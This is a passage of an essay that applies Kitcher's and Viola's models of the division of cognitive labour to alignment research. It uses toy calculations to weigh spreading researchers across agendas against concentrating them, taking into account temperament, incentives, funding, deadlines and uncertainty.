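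Leo Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability may be an example of useful disagreement in alignment. If the results that disappointed Google DeepMind's team are misleading, people who still support the original goal could show that.

### Whether temperament would produce the right spread

An 8 to 2 split requires two people to work on agenda B, which all ten consider less promising. People who enjoy the kind of work B involves may mind this less, so temperament could be an easy way to find volunteers. But the number of people who should work on B does not depend on how many would enjoy it.

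Suppose newcomers choose by taste alone and each has a 20% chance of preferring B. Ten newcomers will split 8 to 2 on average, though some groups will have nobody on B and others will have five. Averaged over all possible groups, the chance of at least one success is about 0.547, slightly better than if everyone joined A. If each newcomer has a 50% chance of preferring B, the average falls to about 0.512, which is worse than if everyone joined A.

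Kitcher shows that ambition can also spread people out. Suppose each successful agenda earns a prize and everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. With all ten people on A, each has a 5.4% chance (0.536 / 10). The first to move to B would have a 6% chance, so one person would move. A second would stay, because their chance would be 5.8% on A and 5.4% on B. Selfish researchers would therefore end up with nine on A and one on B, which gives about 70% of the possible gain without any differences in temperament.

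Funders and employers also influence whether researchers can work on the agenda they prefer. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that the distribution of researchers depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individual choices. Suppose that 20 of 100 newcomers prefer B and the rest prefer A. At the rates in the earlier example of short grants (80% continue on A and 40% on B), about 51 remain on A and 3 on B after two grants. The share working on B has fallen from 20% to 6%, although nobody's temperament has changed.

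It is hard to say whether alignment has too few theorists, because nobody has measured how quickly extra people stop being useful on any agenda. ARC's handful of researchers could be far too few, or enough for a problem that doesn't divide easily among many people. Recruiting people with unusual personalities would achieve little if funders then stopped paying for their work. A funder that wanted more theory could pay for more of it without selecting researchers by temperament.

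### The case for concentration

A shared deadline weakens the argument for spreading out. Suppose the ten researchers have half as much time, so each does half as much work. If the agendas are independent, putting everyone on A now gives a 0.403 chance of success, compared with 0.400 for a 9 to 1 split and 0.393 for 8 to 2. With less time, the ninth and tenth researchers still add enough to A that moving them would lower the group's chance of success.

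Some agendas also need a critical mass of people before they produce much. Kitcher considered a second formula, in which progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and then slows again. If A needs all ten people to reach its full potential, putting everyone on A gives a 0.60 chance of success, an 8 to 2 split gives 0.55, and an even split gives about 0.40. He concluded from a similar calculation for rival theories that a group should divide its effort unless its chance of resolving the theories' problems is low or the benefits of acting immediately are high. People who expect superintelligence within a year or two could reasonably say that alignment is such an exception.

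Both calculations assume that researchers know which agenda is better, which is what Ines and Tom disagree about. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the group has mistaken the worse agenda for the better one. With the original amount of time, putting everyone on the favourite gives an average chance of success of 0.45, and a 6 to 4 split gives 0.53. With half the time, putting everyone on the favourite gives 0.34, and a 7 to 3 split gives 0.36. Even with half the time, the group should put all ten people on the favourite only if it is at least about 92% sure it has picked the better agenda.
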